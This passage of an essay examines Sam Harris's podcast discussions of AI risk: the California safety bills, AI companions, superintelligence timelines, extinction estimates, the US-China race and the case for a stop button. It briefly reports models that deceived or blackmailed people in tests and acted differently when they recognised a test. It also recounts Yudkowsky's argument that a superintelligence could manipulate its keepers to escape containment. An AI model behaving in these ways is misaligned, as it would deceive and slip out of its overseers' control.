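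A California bill, SB 1047, tested the first objection in practice. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety, with the aim of preventing catastrophes such as an attack on the power grid. On 12 August 2024 Harris discussed it in Making Sense's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with the bill's author, the state senator Scott Wiener, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. According to KQED's *Can California Still Lead on AI Regulation Following Newsom’s Veto of AI Safety Bill?*, some prominent technology figures supported the bill and others opposed it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such rules are simply a gift to big companies, and the testing requirement would have fallen on those companies first. A start-up could still have suffered indirectly if a large developer had stopped giving its models away.

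Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Wiener drew lessons from the defeat for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which is less demanding than the bill he vetoed. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, examined SB 53 in October 2025.

Andreessen's warning about China is strongest as an argument against a pause by the United States alone, which is one reason Harris later turned to international agreement. It is a much weaker argument against a safety test that delays a product by a few weeks.

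### AI companions

Harris also told Bloom he had expected the whole culture to be disturbed when a machine passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and can't tell it from a person. By 2026 he had noticed that this disturbance hadn't come. Chatbots passed the test and then, in a sense, failed it by being too good, since no person can write exactly 400 words on any subject in three seconds. People got used to chatbots as they had to calculators.

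Harris said he had "really zero concern" that current language models were conscious, but one still unnerved him. His daughter showed him that a chatbot, probably Claude, failed to say that no number below 1,000 has the letter "a" in its English name. It kept giving wrong answers and apologizing while they laughed. Harris thought its voice began to sound impatient, and the hair on the back of his neck stood up. He expects machines to seem so conscious that most people will lose interest in whether they are.

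Bloom doubted that this would make people treat them well. He cited the psychologist Matti Wilks, who argues that people torture and eat animals even though they know animals suffer. Harris answered that moral concern extends first to whatever is most like us, and that an AI able to argue for itself better than any human would be at the center of that concern. Bloom thought arguments wouldn't be enough without a human voice and apparent emotion.

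Bloom and Harris agreed more about loneliness. Bloom described old people in institutions who have nobody to talk to, and said there isn't enough money in the world to pay for human company for all of them. He thought a good chatbot would be a godsend for them. Harris recalled that not long ago such people were offered something like a stuffed baby seal that blinked and vibrated.

Bloom's reservation was that a lonely person needs to matter to someone. A friend who listens gives up time they could have spent on something else, whereas a chatbot listens because it was built to. Harris suggested that receiving attention may stop meaning anything if the supply is infinite. He then wondered whether people would lose sight of the difference between a friend's attention and a chatbot's, and Bloom conceded that they might.

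The same doubt applies to Harris's 2023 remark to Bartlett that he had no interest in an artificial conversation between two writers he loved. Bartlett objected that Harris knew it was artificial, and that a publisher could sell him a machine-written book under a real author's name. AI companions are a harder case for Harris, because their users generally know they are talking to a machine and value the conversation anyway. His preference for talking to a conscious being may be less common than he assumed, or it may matter less to people who have no one to talk to.

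Bloom was more worried about young people. A chatbot never gets bored, never needs an apology and never tells a teenager that a remark was inappropriate. He feared that someone who grew up with chatbots for company could end up unable to deal with real people.

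## Shorter timelines and the race to superintelligence

By 2025 few people in the AI industry still told Harris that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away. Harris (2025) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in *Countdown to Superintelligence*. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had predicted the rise of chatbots, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. In the episode, published on 12 June, they discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and improve one another until they far surpass people.

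According to a machine-generated summary of Making Sense's *Countdown to Superintelligence*, this takeoff would come around 2027 or 2028. Late in 2025, Kokotajlo moved his own estimate to about 2030, with a lot of uncertainty, because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. A forecast that shifts by two or three years within months is imprecise, but 2030 is still much sooner than anyone counting on 50 years would expect.

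### "Whatever the timeframe"

In the Making Sense episode *Can We Survive AI?* (September 2025), Harris spoke with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been among the first people to make him worry about AI, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their new book was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harris asked what had surprised them. One of them had not expected AI to spend so long able to talk and write some code but unable to do AI research. They said the path of AI development had never been easy to predict, and that they could predict only where it ended.

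Harris also told Yudkowsky he was surprised that companies had not kept their models offline. Yudkowsky answered that when he first raised the danger, people told him they would keep a superintelligence in a fortress on the moon. He couldn't prove that future companies would be careless, so he argued that even careful ones would fail, because the machine could manipulate the people it talked to. Yudkowsky had granted for the sake of argument that companies would be careful, and Harris seems to have mistaken this for a forecast.

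Harris described the ideal as a superintelligence that always accepts correction and keeps trying to increase human flourishing. Yudkowsky thought this mixed up separate goals, since a machine that follows orders differs from one that runs the world benevolently without taking orders. He thought nobody could yet reliably give a superintelligence either goal. Like Harris in the debate with Andreessen, he put little trust in an AI's good answers about ethics. His example was imperial China, which promoted officials who wrote convincing essays on Confucian ethics and so promoted people who knew what examiners wanted to read. By April 2026 Harris and his guests had discussed reports of models that deceived or blackmailed people in tests, and he found it "genuinely sinister" that newer models changed their behavior when they recognized a test.

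In October 2025 Harris previewed a podcast series by journalists Andy Mills and Gregory Warner in the Making Sense episode *The Last Invention*. He recommended the series partly because it covers both sides of the dispute over AI, which he said he doesn't do himself. In the series, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, says most people close to the technology would be surprised if AI took more than about three years to beat humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Mills also interviewed Harris, who said humanity has to walk a tightrope "in this generation" and is racing out onto it already off balance. Harris said his TED talk had warned of an inevitable collision "whatever the timeframe", because people are bad at predicting breakthroughs.

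Harris does not appear to have named a year for superintelligence, and "in this generation" is about as close as he comes. He also does not appear to have given his own probability that it will end in catastrophe.

This also explains what he said about Geoffrey Hinton in April 2026. Hinton had paid little attention to the alignment problem for years, then left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. On Making Sense, Sam Harris told Tristan Harris that Hinton had not really received new information and, as he understood it, had become alarmed because the time horizon had suddenly collapsed. Sam Harris called this a non sequitur, since a machine that would be dangerous in five years would be just as dangerous in 50. He had said in 2016 that every appeal to the time horizon was a non sequitur.

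Hinton's reaction is easier to defend than Sam Harris allows. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could agree that it would be dangerous and still think early safety work a waste, because nobody knew what kind of machine they would have to make safe. Tristan Harris admitted to a similar change of mind when AI suddenly improved. At a conference in about 2015, he had been frustrated that people worried about superintelligence while social media was already doing harm. Sam Harris also treats timing as relevant when he says the tightrope walk can't wait a hundred years.

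### Twenty percent and the Trinity test

Harris relies on other people's estimates of the danger. In the 30 December 2025 episode of *More From Sam*, a Making Sense series, his regular interviewer, Jaron, said he was less frightened than earlier in the year because he thought such a big problem would get attention quickly. Harris said he had found no argument that should comfort him, but that it was hard to stay worried about something so entertaining to think about.

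He admitted that he didn't know how scary the situation was. But he said the people closest to the technology all put the chance that humanity will destroy itself with AI at something like "maybe 20%". The only possible exception he named was the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

Several prominent people have given figures in this range. Fortune (2026) reported Hinton's as 10 to 20 percent. Elon Musk has said about 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said 25 percent in September 2025. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, later put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. But Harris was wrong to say they all do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned of catastrophe but, it seems, hasn't given a number in public, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta talks mostly about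 benefits. The figures also measure different things. Amodei estimated the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include a disaster that most people survive.

Harris asked listeners to imagine that the builders of the atomic bomb had accepted such odds. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, some physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Jaron thought they had put the chance at 10 percent. Harris corrected him and suggested something like one in 10,000.

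The historical figure was even lower than the one Harris gave, if there was one at all. Edward Teller raised the possibility of igniting the atmosphere in 1942, and Hans Bethe soon found it extremely unlikely. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, recalled in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the odds had been above about three in a million. Bethe later said there had been no such chance, because burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. Enrico Fermi did offer bets on the outcome just before the Trinity test, as Harris remembered. Harris's error makes his own case weaker than it could have been, since twenty percent is 2,000 times his figure for Trinity but more than 60,000 times Compton's.

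Nobody can calculate the risk from AI the way the physicists could calculate whether the air would burn. Harris partly anticipated this objection by setting the true probabilities aside and judging people by what they believed when they went ahead. By that standard, someone who believes the risk is 20 percent is behaving far worse than the physicists did. He overstated the 20 percent risk when he called it "coin-toss land", then corrected himself and compared it to rolling a six, which has a chance of about 17 percent.

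The comparison also leaves out rival companies. If the physicists had canceled the test, they would have removed its risk to the atmosphere, but if one AI company stops, the danger may remain much the same. Some companies believe they should build superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible. Fortune (2026) described this theory in its report on a resignation at Anthropic. An executive can therefore put the overall risk at 20 percent and still believe that the company is reducing it, but if every company reasons this way, none of them slows down.

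The value of these estimates is disputed. Judea Pearl dismissed them when he spoke to Harris. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) and the psychologist Steven Pinker discussed where such precise-sounding odds come from, and Pinker thinks the arguments need much more scrutiny. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear was not a marketing stunt and that executives speak more mildly in the press than in private. Someone who has just quit has less reason to promote the company's product, but a sincere estimate can still be badly wrong.

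Sam Harris's argument doesn't require the 20 percent estimate to be accurate. When Tristan Harris said that the acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown is about one in a million per year, Sam Harris replied that nobody in AI is offering odds like that. Even if 20 percent were a hundred times too high, the risk would be one in 500. His argument fails only if the experts are wrong by a much larger factor, as some critics believe. Newport says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. That claim is very confident, given that AI systems already do research-level mathematics.

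Harris acknowledged that technical people can frighten one another for no reason. His example was Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, which he called purely imaginary. But programmers had spent years repairing software, so the lack of widespread failures may show that preparation works.

### The companies and China

Sam Harris told Jaron that one could count on two hands the people making the important decisions, and that he had a low opinion of their moral character. He told Tristan Harris that Altman and Musk had once been "proper doomers" but were now two of about five people in an arms race. Sam Harris felt that the original aim of building AI safely for everyone's benefit had given way to a "wanton reach for trillions of dollars".

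Harris used to know Musk well, and couldn't tell how much he had misjudged him and how much fame, wealth and social media had changed Musk. He called Musk the most depressing example of what social media can do to a human life. He was less severe about Altman, who admits that alignment is a real problem and has for years asked governments to regulate him, though Harris wasn't sure Altman meant it. Anthropic seemed to him to have "a slightly different ethic", at least so far. It had withdrawn from a Pentagon deal when it couldn't get the agreement it wanted, and had just announced that it would share a new model with companies such as Microsoft but not with the public, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Tristan Harris agreed that Anthropic was the safest company, but objected that it kept releasing models after seeing them misbehave. Five months later, Coxon resigned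 from Anthropic, the company Sam Harris had judged most favorably.

Tristan Harris heard from a coach to senior executives at a major AI company that the executives agree with the warnings and ask what they could possibly do. This fits Altman's request for regulation and suggests that competition would push more scrupulous executives in the same direction.

Harris thinks people find the argument about China the hardest to escape, and he has made it forcefully himself. He said that if superintelligence arrives suddenly and its makers can control it, a country two months ahead might "basically win the world", and that nobody should want that country to be a dictatorship. He added that the United States can't be behind in cybersecurity or autonomous weapons, and asked how anyone could slow down and be careful under those conditions.

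He then recalled Tristan Harris's own answer, that America had already won one such race, with social media. "What exactly did we win?" he asked. Tristan Harris said the country had built a psychological weapon and turned it on its own brain, and that the contest that matters is over who governs a technology best. He said that if there were no way to control superintelligence, AI would win the race between the two countries.

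Social media shows that being first doesn't guarantee any benefit, but not that being second would be safe. Americans would have had much the same problems if a Chinese company had invented the news feed, as many parents' worries about TikTok suggest. The reply is strongest if nobody can control the machine. If the winner can control it, the case for beating China, as Harris himself stated it, remains unanswered.

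### The case for speed

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, also have reasons unrelated to China. In *The Last Invention* they look forward to a world in which everyone has an excellent doctor and teacher and AI helps to cure every disease. One of them argues that humanity already faces nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and climate change, and that AI could reduce the total risk even if it adds some of its own. This is a reasonable way to frame the choice, but the answer depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. If AI removed a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from other causes, building it would be a good bet if its own risk were 1 percent, but a terrible one if that risk were 20 percent.

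Tristan Harris answers the optimists by pointing out that cancer drugs can't stop an engineered pathogen, while the pathogen could destroy the world in which cancer drugs matter. Sam Harris called this "a crucial asymmetry". The asymmetry is less general than they suggest, because some of AI's benefits are also defenses. Faster vaccine design would help against the pathogen, and a model that finds security flaws lets companies repair them. Tristan Harris accounts for this elsewhere by recommending that narrow and defensive uses be sped up while general, autonomous systems are held back.

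In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that some prominent people warning about AI in 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this contributed to a backlash, and that the opportunities of AI now drive many political decisions. Harris considers alignment the largest problem, but he told Tristan Harris that it still sounds like science fiction to most people, and that it may be easier to persuade them by talking about what happens if AI works.

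### A film for $14

Harris had made that argument at length to Jaron. He imagined a world in which alignment had never been a problem, nobody misused AI, and AI was curing cancer. Netflix could make a perfect summer film on a laptop for $14 after testing it on a billion brains. Its star could look 32 for the rest of his life. But nobody would have shot the film, edited it or catered for the crew, and Harris asked, "Where's the economy around all of that?"

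A film that costs $14 to make should be cheap to watch, which leaves viewers more money to spend on other things. The caterer's problem is that machines may do those other things too. In April 2026 Harris guessed that people would insist on humans for about 1 percent of current jobs, such as acting Shakespeare or playing in the NBA, and he wasn't sure that nurses' jobs would be safe.

Jaron expected the government to step in quickly. Harris saw nothing in history or the present to suggest that it could, because Americans can't even agree on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He said half would call it obviously necessary and half would call it a catastrophe because people should get their meaning from work. He thought the research on its effects was still ambiguous, and noted that researchers have studied it only in societies where most people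 still have jobs.

Harris was too pessimistic about history. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief package that sent money to most American households within weeks. But those payments were temporary, and Congress acted after the economy had begun to shut down. A permanent income for people who may never work again would reopen the dispute about work that he described.

Tristan Harris gave another reason to doubt that governments would share the wealth, taken from "The Intelligence Curse", an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. A state that gets its money from oil can neglect its people because it doesn't need their labor. A state that got most of its growth from AI could do the same, and its citizens would have lost their bargaining power. He mentioned Norway, which put its oil revenue into a public fund, as a better model. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found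 oil, so the example supports Harris's view that countries need to settle these questions before the wealth arrives.

Harris also thinks success in one country would terrify the others. He imagined that China had proved it had a perfectly obedient superintelligence, and put the chance that the United States would simply bomb it at 50-50. Harris rarely gives odds of his own, and these are hard to take literally, since China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the danger doesn't depend on the exact number, because a government that expected permanent defeat might take risks it would normally refuse.

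### The stop button

Harris told Jaron that a sane and competent government would put all its effort into a global approach. He said he was not talking about stopping development, because he didn't think that was possible "under any regime". A few minutes later he said "we need to be able to hit the stop button somehow". He wanted the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia to form an alliance that could take back its supply chains and credibly threaten China with a return to poverty. He would also offer China cooperation on global problems.

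The two statements are compatible if the button is for emergencies. A government can expect development to continue and still want a way to halt it when a system starts to escape control. An emergency stop is more modest than the pause Sam Harris favored in 2023. But he didn't say what would justify pressing the button, or how anyone would check that all sides had stopped. Tristan Harris was more specific in April 2026, when he proposed outlawing AI that repeatedly rewrites itself without human involvement and imprisoning anyone who builds it.

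A bigger difficulty is that Harris wants leverage over China, but most of the reckless people he describes run American companies that the US government barely regulates. Moving factories out of China would do nothing to stop OpenAI. The plan would require the United States to accept the same limits. Harris blames Donald Trump "to an extraordinary degree" for the country's retreat from its allies, and believes that Kamala Harris, whom he didn't consider a good candidate, would have kept looking for shared solutions.

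The democracies have leverage, mainly because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch and Japanese equipment and Taiwanese factories. China showed in 2025 that it has some too, when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that Western manufacturers need. A threat to impoverish China could also worsen the hostility that made Harris think a war over superintelligence was likely.

Hinton suggests a less coercive approach in *The Last Invention*. He argues that no government wants AI to take power from it, and that China knows an AI that took over the United States would soon spread. Countries could therefore keep secret how they make AI more intelligent while sharing research on how to make it not want to take over. This would work only if the shared research didn't reveal how to make AI more intelligent.

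In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Tristan Harris cited the agreement as proof that rivals can cooperate when the stakes are high enough, although neither side gave up much by making it. Sam Harris agreed that there has to be "a carve out for the end of the world", but he thought an accident on the scale of Chernobyl might now be the best case, because it could frighten both countries into negotiating.

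On 26 May 2026 Harris talked about AI-generated music on Making Sense, and on 25 June he and Jaron discussed one-world government, a topic from the Making Sense community. That summer he spoke with the investor Vinod Khosla in the Making Sense episode "When Robots Take Over". On 20 October he returned to the race for AGI with Roose in another episode, "The Birth of AGI". On 3 November he asked the sociologist Sherry Turkle on the podcast about AI therapists and whether a performance of empathy can be enough.
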